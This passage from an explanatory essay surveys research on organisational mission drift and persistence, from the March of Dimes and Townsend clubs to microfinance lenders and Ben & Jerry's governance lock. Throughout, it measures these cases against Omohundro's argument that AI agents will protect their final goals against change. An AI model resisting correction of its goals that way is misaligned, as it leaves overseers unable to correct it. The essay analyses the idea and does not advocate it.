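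Federal support would last only about three years, after which the farm would have to cover its own costs. The founders hoped that local people would make up the difference by working on the farm, buying its vegetables and serving on its committees without pay, but too little of this help came. Finney and McGranahan blame poverty, a lack of training, weak community ties and flaws in the original design, among other things. The farm turned increasingly to large commercial buyers, and the benefits to members gradually declined but did not disappear.

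Meanwhile the farm had grown from fewer than 100 acres to more than 500. A consultant had told the founders they would need 100 acres to feed 3,000 people. At that rate, 500 acres of vegetables could have fed about 15,000, more than the population of the area the farm served. The farm was becoming far more capable of carrying out its original mission but was doing less of it, because its members couldn't pay what the crop cost to grow.

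Finney and McGranahan conclude that the farm had no other way to survive after its local plan failed. Selling to commercial buyers had been one of the farm's aims from the start, though, so the farm shifted its emphasis between two goals more than it adopted a new one. Its members also needed free vegetables less, because welfare payments and emergency food aid were increasing during the same years.

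Poverty can pull an organisation away from its mission, but Grimes, Williams and Zhao argue in *Anchors Aweigh* that great wealth can too, because leaders of very rich organisations can afford to experiment. Their example is America Online, whose soaring share price allowed it to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. They predict that organisations with just enough money will stay closest to their core business, since such organisations neither depend on outsiders nor have cash to spare. They don't test this prediction.

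Organisations also change because they copy one another. In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike. Governments and funders impose similar requirements on all of them. When nobody is sure what works, organisations imitate those that seem successful. And they hire professionals who learned the same methods at similar schools.

DiMaggio and Powell were writing mainly about structures and practices. An organisation can adopt these without changing its purpose, as when a charity copies another's accounting system, but some practices bring new priorities with them. Grimes and colleagues cite a study of American liberal arts colleges that adopted "enrollment management", a set of techniques for recruiting students. Although it looked like a routine administrative improvement, it exposed the colleges to market values that clashed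 with their traditional commitment to teaching. Imitation may also explain some of the changes in mission statements that Koch and colleagues found.

### When the cause is lost

The Townsend movement took its name from Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor who proposed in 1933 that the government pay retired people over 60 a pension of $200 a month. Clubs formed across the United States to support the plan. After Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 and the economy recovered, the movement lost most of its support, but many of the clubs carried on.

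The sociologist Sheldon Messinger studied the decline of the Townsend movement in a 1955 article. He observed that an organisation can remain intact long after the movement that created it has lost momentum. While the Townsend movement was growing, its leaders could recruit people by promising them the pension. Once few people believed the pension would come, the leaders needed other ways to keep members and raise money. They turned to social activities, which had originally been a way to attract people to the cause. Messinger concluded that keeping the organisation going had become the main aim, even at the expense of its mission.

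Here the mission had become hopeless before the organisation turned away from it. Members who still wanted the pension, and valued the clubs only as a way to win it, would have had little reason to stay, while those who enjoyed the card games and the company had a good reason. The membership could therefore have come to consist mostly of people who valued the clubs for their own sake, even if nobody's wishes changed.

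#### The March of Dimes

Success threatened to leave the polio foundation that became the March of Dimes without a mission. Its president, Basil O'Connor, foresaw this in 1951, when Jonas Salk began to develop a vaccine with the foundation's money. According to *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008), which draws on the foundation's archives, O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete. He asked a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to take charge of worrying about the future.

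Glasser began by finding out what the foundation's supporters thought of it. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 members of the public, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 local leaders and another 1,000 members of the public. The results suggested that the foundation could take on other health problems if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers. The sociologist David Sills used the Columbia interviews in *The Volunteers* (1957), which discussed a possible new mission before the foundation had announced one. Sills thought the foundation was well placed to make the change, partly because many volunteers valued it for more than its work on polio.

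Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new mission. One was that the problem should threaten people of every class in every part of the country, because the foundation raised its money in small gifts from millions of people. He found 16 problems that needed urgent attention and narrowed them to four: old age, mental illness, arthritis and birth defects. The foundation's leaders recognised old age as an enormous public health problem but rejected it because they thought it offered no clear path for research, looked too much like welfare and wouldn't interest the chapters. Mental illness gave volunteers too little to do. Arthritis and birth defects were more like polio, since both could disable children and seemed suitable for the kind of research the foundation already funded.

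The foundation had built its chapters, fundraising campaigns and research programme to defeat polio, and it now looked for a goal that would make good use of them. This reversed the usual relation between means and ends. O'Connor said that it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to disband the organisation. He may well have been right, but he couldn't have derived that conclusion from the goal of defeating polio.

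In July 1958 he announced that the foundation would work on arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the nervous system, as well as polio. He described the foundation as a "flexible force" that would not confine itself to any particular disease. The public didn't respond. Most people saw arthritis as an inevitable part of growing old, and they knew little about birth defects because families tended to keep affected children out of sight.

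Donations reached more than $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, and they owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that care, but he ended the programme in 1960. Many volunteers found this wrenching, and an unexpected number left as headquarters merged chapters to save money. The foundation had therefore taken up its new mission before finishing the old one. The vaccine could prevent new cases, but people who already had polio still needed help, and the foundation stopped paying for their care while it was spending money on other diseases.

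The foundation narrowed its mission in 1964, when it handed its arthritis work to a new Arthritis Foundation. It then concentrated on preventing birth defects. Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the standard test of newborn babies' health, had been travelling the country to explain birth defects to the public. The 1965 campaign raised more than the previous year's, the first increase in a decade.

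Baghdady and Maddock conclude that a new mission should be as focused and as easy to understand as the old one. The dates only partly support this. Donations began to fall straight after the vaccine succeeded in 1955, three years before O'Connor announced the broad programme, so the programme can't have caused the whole decline. O'Connor observed that income had fallen in step with the number of polio cases. The recovery also has several possible causes, since the foundation paid off its debts, trained its volunteers and increased its publicity in the same period as it narrowed its mission.

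Donations also recovered slowly, and didn't pass their 1954 level until the 1980s, even before adjusting for inflation. By 2008 the March of Dimes had annual revenues of more than $244 million, but American consumer prices had risen more than sevenfold since 1954, so this was worth only about half as much as the 1954 donations. The organisation survived its change of mission but never regained the support it had when it was fighting polio.

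### When a departure is an adaptation

People often accuse an organisation of abandoning its mission when it does something new, and Grimes and colleagues think they are sometimes too quick to do so. In their theory, mission drift is a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they think it stands for. Outsiders judge the gap by asking whether the organisation is still being true to itself and whether it is responding to changes in the world around it, and a change can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

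Some researchers expect outsiders to be more forgiving of a change in mission if the organisation's leaders seem to have planned it. Google's original mission was to organise the world's information, but it later invested in robotics and biotechnology, and observers mostly treated this as a deliberate extension of the company. The researchers also expect an organisation to seem more responsive if it changes its core business than if it changes only peripheral activities. The clothing company Liz Claiborne made formal office wear for professional women. When offices became more casual in the 1990s, it made only piecemeal changes, and its performance declined.

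These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, and the March of Dimes fits it awkwardly. Its leaders planned their change for five years, announced it on national television and altered the core of what the foundation did, but donors still drifted away. The donors thought the job was done, and don't seem to have thought that the foundation had betrayed its principles or failed to respond to events.

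A definition that depends on what outsiders perceive also doesn't show whether the mission itself has changed. If a charity quietly stopped helping the poorest people in its area and nobody noticed, it would not have drifted in this sense. A charity that replaced an ineffective treatment with a better one might look inconsistent to its donors, even though it was serving its mission more faithfully.

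Adapting can help the organisation, the mission or both. Liz Claiborne's customers wanted different clothes, and the company would probably have done better if it had supplied them. But if its founder's final goal had been to dress women formally for work, success in casual wear would have saved the company without serving that goal. Similarly, the cooperative farm's commercial sales were a means to its original mission if they paid for free vegetables, but were replacing that mission if they took land and labour that would otherwise have fed its members. To tell which, one would have to track the food and paid hours members received each year and compare them with what they would have received if the farm had stayed small or closed.

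### What each mechanism requires

Each of these processes depends on particular conditions, so none is inevitable. They also complicate, in different ways, the argument that an agent will protect its final goals. That argument assumes that the agent foresees a change to its goals, can influence it and judges it by its current goals.

| What happens | What it requires | Why the mission isn't protected |
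|---|---|---|
| Leaders put the organisation first | Leaders whose interests differ from the mission, and members who can't easily supervise or replace them | The people in charge judge the future partly by other goals |
| Rules become ends | Strict discipline, secure careers and cases that the rules did not anticipate | Hardly anyone inside notices the change |
| Measures replace the goal | A goal that is hard to measure, and rewards that depend on a substitute | Staff respond to the rewards, and managers see only the measure |
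| Allies gain a say in policy | Outsiders who can threaten or protect the organisation, and who want something different | Leaders give up one aim to save another |
| Funders or customers redirect the work | Few other sources of money | Leaders see the change but can't afford to prevent it |
| Organisations copy one another | Uncertainty about what works, shared requirements or staff with similar training | New priorities arrive along with practices that look merely technical |
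| Upkeep replaces the cause | A cause that seems hopeless, and people who value the organisation for other reasons | The people who cared most about the cause have little reason to stay |
| A new mission succeeds the old one | A goal that can be completed, and resources that are useful for something else | The old goal leaves little to do |

Most of these mechanisms can change a mission without any turnover, and some depend on people staying. Michels's leaders were hard to remove, and Merton's officials had jobs for life. O'Connor ran the polio foundation from its creation, refused to settle for anything less than defeating polio, and then led it into a different mission himself. Turnover can also matter when successors care about different things than the founders did, especially if the organisation hires many people who trained elsewhere.

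A goal that is easy to measure isn't always safer. The March of Dimes, founded to fight polio, could count cases of the disease, so it was unlikely to mistake some other number for success. But its donors could count them too, and they stopped giving once there were few new cases. Its later mission, to improve the health of babies, is much harder to measure and will probably never be finished.

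## Which missions last, and does growth make the difference?

Many organisations still do roughly what their founders set them up to do. Sociologists explain this partly by what happens at the founding and partly by how hard important changes become afterwards. Michels thought a party would drift from its purpose as it grew, but some later theorists expected size to make an organisation's core features more rigid.

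### Imprinting and inertia

In 1965 Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations keep features of the period in which their kind first appeared. The building trade, for example, took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution, and it still relied on specialised craftsmen and small subcontractors long after other industries had moved into factories. Sociologists now call this process *imprinting*. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik divided it into three parts: an organisation is unusually open to influence for a short period, it takes on features that reflect its surroundings during that period, and it keeps those features even when its surroundings change a good deal. Features that last while the surroundings stay the same are little evidence of imprinting, because a brewery, for example, may keep making beer only because its customers still want it.

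According to *Adaptation or Persistence* (Alexy, Poetz and colleagues, 2021), Stinchcombe expected organisations' early features to last only while nobody had found anything better, or while vested interests, a lack of resources or outside pressure hindered change.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a related theory, *structural inertia*, in 1984. They assumed that customers, investors and employees prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to repeat the same routines, and those routines make it hard to change. Reliable organisations survive more often, so the survivors tend to be the ones that resist change. Hannan and Freeman accepted that organisations can alter their core features, but argued that doing so is slow and dangerous. They ranked four of these features from hardest to easiest to change: mission, form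 of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. In their example, a university replaces its textbooks all the time but would find it extremely difficult to switch from the liberal arts to vocational training.

They also expected inertia to increase with age and size. If they were right, growth should help a mission to last.

Neither theory requires anyone to protect the mission deliberately, the way Omohundro's agents protect their goals. Under structural inertia, a mission can last for a century because changing it would disrupt too many routines, even if nobody in the organisation would choose it today. A mission's long life is therefore weak evidence that anyone was protecting it.

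### Changing a founder's blueprint

The best-known test of these ideas, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), examined what happened when young technology firms in Silicon Valley abandoned their founders' ideas about how to employ people.

Researchers from Stanford began visiting the firms in the mid-1990s, when a typical one was about six years old. They asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. They classified the answers by what was supposed to bind employees to the firm, how the firm chose them, and how it controlled their work. The combination of these three is the firm's *employment blueprint*. Under a "commitment" blueprint, for example, the firm relies on a family-like bond, hires people who fit its culture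 and lets colleagues keep one another in line. Under an "engineering" blueprint, the most common of the standard types, the firm offers interesting work and hires for specific skills.

In about half of the firms, the chief executive's blueprint differed from the founder's. The researchers followed 154 firms until June 2001 and counted 28 failures, meaning firms that closed, vanished without trace, or sold themselves in circumstances that commentators regarded as a defeat. The table compares failure rates with those of firms that had neither changed their blueprint nor brought in an outsider as chief executive, after allowing for differences in industry, revenue, funding and market conditions. The ranges are based on the study's coefficients and standard errors, and show roughly which values the data don't rule out.

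| What had changed | Number of firms | Failure rate, relative to no change | Rough 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 33 | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 9 |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 times | 0.2 to 5 |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 times | 1.0 to 9 |

Hannan and colleagues conclude that changing a firm's blueprint is more dangerous than replacing its chief executive. Firms that changed their blueprint clearly failed more often, but the evidence for the comparison is weaker. Only 18 firms had brought in an outside chief executive and kept their blueprint, and the estimate for them is so uncertain that hiring an outsider could be just as dangerous as changing the blueprint.

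Changing the blueprint did not clearly affect a firm's chances of going public. Among the 42 firms that did go public during the study, those that had changed only their blueprint grew about 5 per cent less in market value each month. If that gap lasted for three years, a firm with a stable blueprint would be worth about 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed its blueprint. The exact multiple is unreliable because there were so few firms and the stock market boomed and crashed during the study.

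Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Rigoglioso (2007), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that some firms moved to tighter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Such a firm might have failed for lack of money, whatever it did about its staff. Hannan and colleagues adjusted for revenue and venture capital and found no other measured factor that predicted a change of blueprint. They also point out that investors didn't value firms that had changed blueprint differently on their first day of trading, which they probably would have done if the change had signalled a visible weakness. These checks make it less likely that existing problems explain the failures, but they don't rule it out.

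An earlier paper from the same project, *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), suggests how the damage might happen. It found that more employees left when a firm changed its blueprint, that the departures seemed to be concentrated among the most senior staff, and that this turnover hurt the firm's later performance. Baron, Hannan and Burton attribute the departures to disenchantment among long-serving employees, who had joined a firm that worked differently.

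A blueprint, however, describes how a firm treats its staff, which can change separately from its mission. A maker of heart monitors could go from a family-like culture to a strict bureaucracy without caring any less about heart patients, or it could keep its culture and start making video games. If Hannan and Freeman's ranking is right, missions should be even harder to change than blueprints, but the Silicon Valley researchers didn't measure missions.

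Hannan told Rigoglioso that bureaucratic and autocratic blueprints work better as a company grows, but that moving to them is dangerous for a firm that began with a looser one. Growth can therefore give an organisation a reason to make a risky change. In this study, founders who began with a commitment blueprint did well early on, and none of their firms failed, although the sample included only 11 such founders.

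### Principles that outlast their applications

An organisation can keep a principle while changing almost everything it does to follow it. Alexy and colleagues studied eight young technology ventures, using documents, visits and 21 interviews with founders. They identified 121 occasions when the founders received feedback that could have led them to reorganise. On nearly all of them, the founders changed at least one practical arrangement, such as who did which task or how people shared information. But the founders replaced the principles behind those arrangements in only two of the eight ventures, and other members had already held the new principles without pushing for them.

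The remaining founders kept their principles in one of two ways. Most often they *entrenched* them, holding on for almost ideological reasons even when feedback suggested they shouldn't. Sometimes they *reinterpreted* them, either extending them to questions the principles hadn't covered or reading them more flexibly to accommodate new arrangements.

Entrenchment is close to what the argument for goal-content integrity predicts. The founders received evidence against the principle and had the power to drop it, but they kept it. Entrenchment may still differ from goal-content integrity, because a founder who clings to a way of organising meetings could be harming the goal the meetings were meant to serve, much as Merton's officials did with their rules.

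Principles persist more easily when they can be reinterpreted, but their persistence is then less informative. One principle in the study was to coordinate face to face as far as possible, and weekly meetings, daily meetings and Skype calls could all count as following it. A principle this broad will survive most changes in practice. The ventures were also at most two years old when the study began, and the evidence about their principles came mostly from the founders, who may have liked to think of themselves as consistent.

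Founders' influence can last after they leave, though not necessarily in the form they intended. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, observed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The remaining members passed on the original imprint from below, while new leaders and outside pressures reshaped it. The imprint survived, but its function and form changed over time. This is a study of one organisation, so it can't show how often members manage to preserve a founding imprint.

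### Two exceptions to Michels

The International Typographical Union, a trade union of North American printers, is the most famous exception to Michels's rule that a few leaders take over any large organisation. Two parties competed for the union's offices, and members regularly voted their leaders out. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described the union in *Union Democracy* (1956).

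Lipset, Trow and Coleman traced this to the way printers lived and worked. Many worked at night, so they made friends with one another and formed their own clubs, where they could discuss union politics outside the leaders' control. The union had also grown out of local unions that valued their independence. Officials weren't paid much more than skilled printers, so one who lost an election could go back to printing without a large drop in pay. In the German Social Democratic Party, by contrast, an official who lost his post might have had to return to manual labour.

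The case shows that a large organisation can avoid oligarchy, but not that this is easy, since few unions had all these advantages. It also concerns who governs an organisation rather than what the organisation is for. Members who can dismiss their leaders will hold them to the mission only if they believe in it themselves. Many ordinary German Social Democrats were apparently not set on revolution, so a more democratic party might have given up that goal sooner.

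The Woman's Christian Temperance Union is a more direct exception to Michels's theory, because its leaders stuck to the programme at the expense of the organisation. According to Joseph Gusfield's 1955 study, the union at first drew many of its local leaders from the families of professional and business men, and they saw temperance partly as a way of helping the poor. Drinking later became respectable among the middle classes, especially after the repeal of national prohibition in 1933. Local leaders then came less often from prosperous homes and more often from lower-middle-class and working-class ones. The union turned its disapproval from the drinking poor to the drinking middle class, but still demanded total abstinence.

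In the Townsend clubs, by contrast, the people who cared most about the cause had little reason to stay. The temperance union offered less to people who doubted abstinence, so they had little reason to join or remain. Membership shrank and changed in both organisations, but the Townsend movement drifted from its mission while the temperance union became more rigid about its own. To predict how losing members will affect a mission, one has to know who is leaving. Because both organisations were in decline, they provide little evidence about the effects of growth.

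### Counting missions

Single cases can't show how often missions last. The most useful evidence on this comes from Koch and colleagues' study of charities' mission statements in Minneapolis and St Paul. They sampled 326 of the area's 1,601 public charities, interviewed the heads of 229 in 1980–81, and went back three times. For the 155 that survived and had usable records, they noted which of nine activities and 13 groups of beneficiaries each mission statement mentioned. They then tested what predicted those mentions four years later, for the periods 1984–88 and 1988–92.

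The best predictor by far was the earlier statement. In their main model for activities, mentioning an activity had a coefficient of 5.07. Coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms of odds, where the odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. So mentioning an activity multiplied the odds of mentioning it again four years later by

e^5.07 ≈ 159

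Suppose a charity whose statement leaves out housing has a 2 per cent chance of including it four years later, which is roughly what the model implies for an average organisation. Its odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. For an otherwise identical charity that already mentions housing, the odds are 159 times as high, or about 3.2, which is a probability of about 76 per cent.

That is strong persistence from one survey to the next, but it still allows a lot of change within a generation. If the probability stayed at 76 per cent in each four-year period, and charities never restored an activity they had dropped, about 44 per cent (0.76³) would still mention housing after 12 years.

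An organisation's partners also mattered, meaning the other nonprofits in the study with which it exchanged information, staff or clients, or where its head knew someone personally. If half of an organisation's partners, weighted by the strength of their ties, mentioned an activity, its odds of mentioning that activity four years later were about 3.6 times those of an otherwise alike organisation whose partners didn't mention it. Organisations may learn from their partners or adjust to work with them. They may also choose partners that are already moving towards the same activities, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study why the ties formed.

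Neither the share of income from government nor reliance on donations and volunteers predicted changes in mission statements overall. In 15 of 17 separate models for particular activities or beneficiaries, neither had a significant effect. Koch and colleagues conclude that, in their sample, "mission did not follow money". This counts against a simple version of resource dependence theory, though funding could have had effects that appeared and faded within four years.

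An organisation's budget didn't matter much either. In one model, organisations that spent more were slightly less likely to list any given activity later on, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the model included their partners' missions.

#### Size and growth

Comparing large organisations with small ones doesn't show what happens to one organisation as it grows. A hospital that opened with a budget of $10 million is the same size as a food bank that has just tripled its budget to $10 million, but only the food bank has been through the kind of change that worried Michels.

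Berlan's *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word* (2013) comes closer to testing growth. He used nearly 2,000 annual tax filings from 1997 to 2010, submitted by 152 American nonprofits that worked internationally. Each filing includes a short description of the organisation's purpose. Berlan found 266 notable changes of wording from one filing to the next, and he judged that 131 were substantive because they altered the range of things the organisation could do. That is fewer than one substantive change per organisation over the period.

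Neither revenue nor age predicted these changes. Berlan also compared each organisation only with itself in other years, so that lasting differences between organisations couldn't affect the result. Revenue still had no significant effect on whether an organisation changed its description.

This is the best evidence here that growth doesn't erode missions, but it has a large gap. Berlan measured revenue in millions of dollars, so his model treats growth from $1 million to $11 million the same as growth from $500 million to $510 million, though only the first would transform an organisation. The nonprofits were also about 24 years old on average, so many had probably already grown from a few friends into an institution with departments.

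In Berlan's study, organisations with a formal membership were also less likely to change the wording of their missions, perhaps because members have to approve changes or would object to them. Organisations that spent a larger share of their budget on a single programme were less likely to make substantive changes. Growth might therefore matter more when an organisation adds programmes than when it does more of the same, although Berlan didn't test this directly.

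In one of his case studies, a charity adopted a more demanding interpretation of its mission as it grew. Leaders of the American water industry founded Water For People in 1991. For about a decade it ran separate water and sanitation projects around the world, often at the suggestion of donors or volunteers. It then moved to long-term programmes in particular communities, and later aimed to reach everyone in them permanently. Its annual revenue was below $2 million until 2003 and above $13 million in 2011. It's hard to tell whether the money made the new approach possible or the new approach attracted the money, but the charity doesn't seem to have lost its purpose as it grew.

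#### Money and conduct

Research that looks beyond the wording of the mission has found that funding does matter. *Predicting Mission Alignment and Preventing Mission Drift* (Ma, Jing and Han, 2018) compared organisations' mission statements with descriptions of their programmes using cosine similarity. In its simplest form, this method counts the words in each text and measures how closely their proportions match. Texts with no words in common score 0, and texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1. Programmes matched missions more closely in organisations with more income from individual donors and service charges, and less closely in those with more income from organisational donors and membership dues.

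*The swaying power of business* tracks how 214 Chinese corporate foundations, charities that companies set up and sponsor, used their money from 2009 to 2022. When a company changed its mix of businesses, its foundation became more likely to change its giving.

These findings conflict less with those from Minnesota than they seem to. A corporate foundation has one dominant sponsor, while many of the Minnesota charities could draw on several kinds of income. Also, the two later studies looked at programmes and giving, which can change to suit donors while the mission statement stays the same. Koch and colleagues did compare the statements with the activities managers reported, and the match was strong for most activities but much weaker for science and education.

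### Small loans and larger lenders

Microfinance institutions provide loans, savings accounts and other financial services to poor people whom ordinary banks won't serve. They are useful for studying missions because they record whom they lend to and how much. *A meta-analysis examining the nature of trade-offs in microfinance* (Reichert, 2016) reports that they grew from 16.5 million clients worldwide at the end of 1997 to more than 204 million at the end of 2012. Most of the early ones were charities that relied on subsidies. In 1992 the Bolivian charity PRODEM became BancoSol, a bank with shareholders, and much of the industry has since become more commercial.

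Critics worry that commercial lenders will leave the poorest people behind, because small loans are expensive to make relative to their size. If arranging and collecting any loan costs $15, the cost is 15 per cent of a $100 loan but only 1.5 per cent of a $1,000 loan. A lender that needs to cover its costs therefore has a reason to prefer the larger one. For this reason, researchers often use average loan size as a sign of mission drift, assuming that poorer people borrow less.

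In a 2010 paper, Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm looked for this pattern in 11 years of data from lenders in many countries. They found that average loan size had not risen across the industry. Lenders tended to make larger loans when their average profits rose, but also when their average costs rose. So a lender that became more efficient might be able to earn more and still serve poor clients.

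Later studies reached different conclusions. *Social Versus Financial Return in Microfinance* (2015) used 1,508 observations from 2004 to 2010 and found that lenders who reached more poor people tended to earn higher returns. Sherpa (2025) found that changing from nonprofit to profit-making reduced Nepalese institutions' profitability at first but increased it in the long run. Client numbers and loan sizes were both rising at the profit-making institutions, which Sherpa takes as a sign of mission drift. But more clients could equally mean that the mission was reaching more people. Because these institutions had changed their legal form as well as growing, the study doesn't show the effect of growth alone.

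Reichert tried to explain such disagreements by combining 274 findings from 61 studies. Whether a study found a conflict between financial and social goals depended partly on its methods. Studies that used efficiency measures were more likely to find one, and those that used Mix Market, a database to which lenders report voluntarily, were less likely to. Lenders who choose to report may differ from those who don't, or may leave out unflattering figures. Hermes and Hudon (2018) reviewed close to 170 papers and listed size, age and type of organisation among the most important influences that researchers had examined. The literature therefore gives reasons to expect a conflict in some cases, but it doesn't support a general rule that lenders abandon the poor as they grow.

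Average loan size is also an ambiguous measure. Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor clients who each borrow $100, and a few years later its average loan is $300. It may have dropped its original clients and replaced them with 1,000 better-off people who borrow $300 each. Or the original clients may have done well and now need larger loans. Or the lender may have kept all its poor clients at $100 and added 1,000 richer ones at $500, perhaps using the profit from them to pay for the small loans. The average is the same in all three cases, but only the first is clearly a loss of the mission.

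A rising average also can't show whether a lender ever did what it promised. In its summary of a 2019 paper by Mersland, Samuel Anokye Nyarko and Ariane Szafarz, MicroCapital distinguishes a lender's gradual loss of interest in poor communities from a mismatch between its actions and its published mission, and counts both as mission drift.

### Which organisations get studied

Researchers usually choose an organisation for a case study because something interesting happened to it. Michels wrote about a revolutionary party that had grown cautious, and Messinger about a movement that had outlived its cause. Lipset, Trow and Coleman picked a union because it was unusually democratic, and Berlan selected Water For People because it had changed so much. Cases like these can show how a mission changes or survives, but they can't show how often each happens. Books about ten organisations that lost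 their missions would look much the same whether only those ten out of a thousand had lost them or all thousand had.

Larger samples have a different problem because organisations drop out of them. Nearly a third of the Minnesota charities had disappeared from the study by 1996, and the analysis covers only those that remained. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate persistence, because organisations that stick to their missions may be more likely to survive.

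Studying only the organisations that survived could make missions look either more or less lasting than they are. In a hypothetical group of 200 charities, 100 keep their missions and 100 change them. If changing is dangerous, perhaps 80 of those that keep their missions survive, compared with 50 of those that change them. A researcher who studies the survivors will then find that 62 per cent kept their missions, when the true figure is 50 per cent. If changing helps organisations survive, those numbers might be reversed, and the researcher will find that only 38 per cent did. The Silicon Valley results suggest that changing core features is dangerous, but the cooperative farm in Cotton County apparently had to change to survive. Researchers would need to follow the organisations that closed to tell which bias is larger.

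Most of the counts also rely on what organisations write about themselves, and Berlan's data show that this can be misleading. In 2008 the odds that a nonprofit had changed the wording of its purpose were about four and a half times as high as in 1998, his comparison year. Berlan thinks the main cause was a new tax form that displayed the mission description more prominently. The people filling it in probably took more care over the wording, and some may have been recording changes that had happened years before. The financial crisis is a less likely cause, because the jump didn't continue into 2009 and 2010.

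It is just as easy to mistake an unchanged mission statement for an unchanged mission. Berlan also describes a nonprofit that created a new post to lead its programmes. Within a year it had moved from scattered one-off projects to a long-term presence in particular communities and was using new criteria to make decisions, all without changing its mission statement.

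## Can an organisation bind itself to its mission?

Founders who expect their mission to fade can try to protect it with a *mission lock*, a legal or governance device meant to stop later owners or managers from abandoning it. This is the closest thing organisations have to the deliberate goal protection that Omohundro expected of AI systems, because the founders foresee the change, judge it by their present goal and have some power to stop it. If the mission fades anyway, the explanation can't be that the founders failed to see the danger.

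### What the locks are for

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described what they called *amoral drift*, in which market pressure makes companies abandon their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, summarises their argument. A bidder offers to buy a listed company and make it more profitable by letting it pollute. Each shareholder weighs the price against the damage, but counts the damage only to the extent that their own decision is likely to affect the outcome.

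Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling to a bidder who would make the company pollute, but would give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that her shares will decide the matter, the pollution counts for only $5 in her decision, so she sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins even though they would all prefer a clean company. Managers who expect such a bid may start polluting first, to keep their jobs.

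The simplest defence is to write the mission down, but this achieves little unless the words bind someone. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, where it had no legal force, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out. A purpose in a company's charter has more weight, especially if the company is a *public benefit corporation*. In Delaware, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

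Delaware law doesn't fix how much weight directors of a public benefit corporation must give to profit. They could give it 20 per cent or 90 per cent, and their decision will stand if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose a balance that some person of sound judgement would approve. Only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company, can sue to enforce the balance. The form therefore protects directors who want to put the mission first, but does little to make other directors do so. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Its directors might have distrusted Elon Musk, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duties. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered more than the price.

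Founders can also give control to people who don't profit from the company. A foundation or trust may hold most of the votes, or a special board may be able to overrule the owners. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) studies the strongest version, in which a company raises money from investors but lets *self-appointed guardians* decide how much profit to sacrifice for the mission. The guardians choose their own successors, and investors can't normally replace them. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

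### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice-cream company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control when they sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50 per cent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company. To secure the deal, Unilever accepted a board on which independent directors held nine of the 11 seats. These directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. They were primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

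For about 20 years the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the directors' account, they objected that the closure would damage the local economy and conflict with the mission, and Unilever kept the factory open.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values, so it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The independent directors had pushed for this over Unilever's objections. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. Unilever also quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it had published disappointing results in the same period. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to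 sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories.

The directors sued Unilever that July, settled in December and sued again in 2024. Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum then imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

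Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. (Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.) Their description fits the decision on Israel, but that was one decision in two decades. Judging the whole arrangement would require knowing what Unilever would have done without the independent directors, and the Waterbury factory suggests that they sometimes made a difference. In the 2022 settlement, Unilever also promised to buy from Palestinian almond farmers, although the directors later accused it of breaking that promise.

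The case also shows that a lock can protect the people who guard a mission without fixing what the mission means. The merger agreement allowed the company's objectives to evolve provided they stayed consistent with its "historical social mission", and the charter called that mission progressive but "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was neither historical nor nonpartisan. The directors held that it fell within their responsibility for the mission. The wording had not changed since 2000, but the directors had the job of interpreting it.

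### OpenAI

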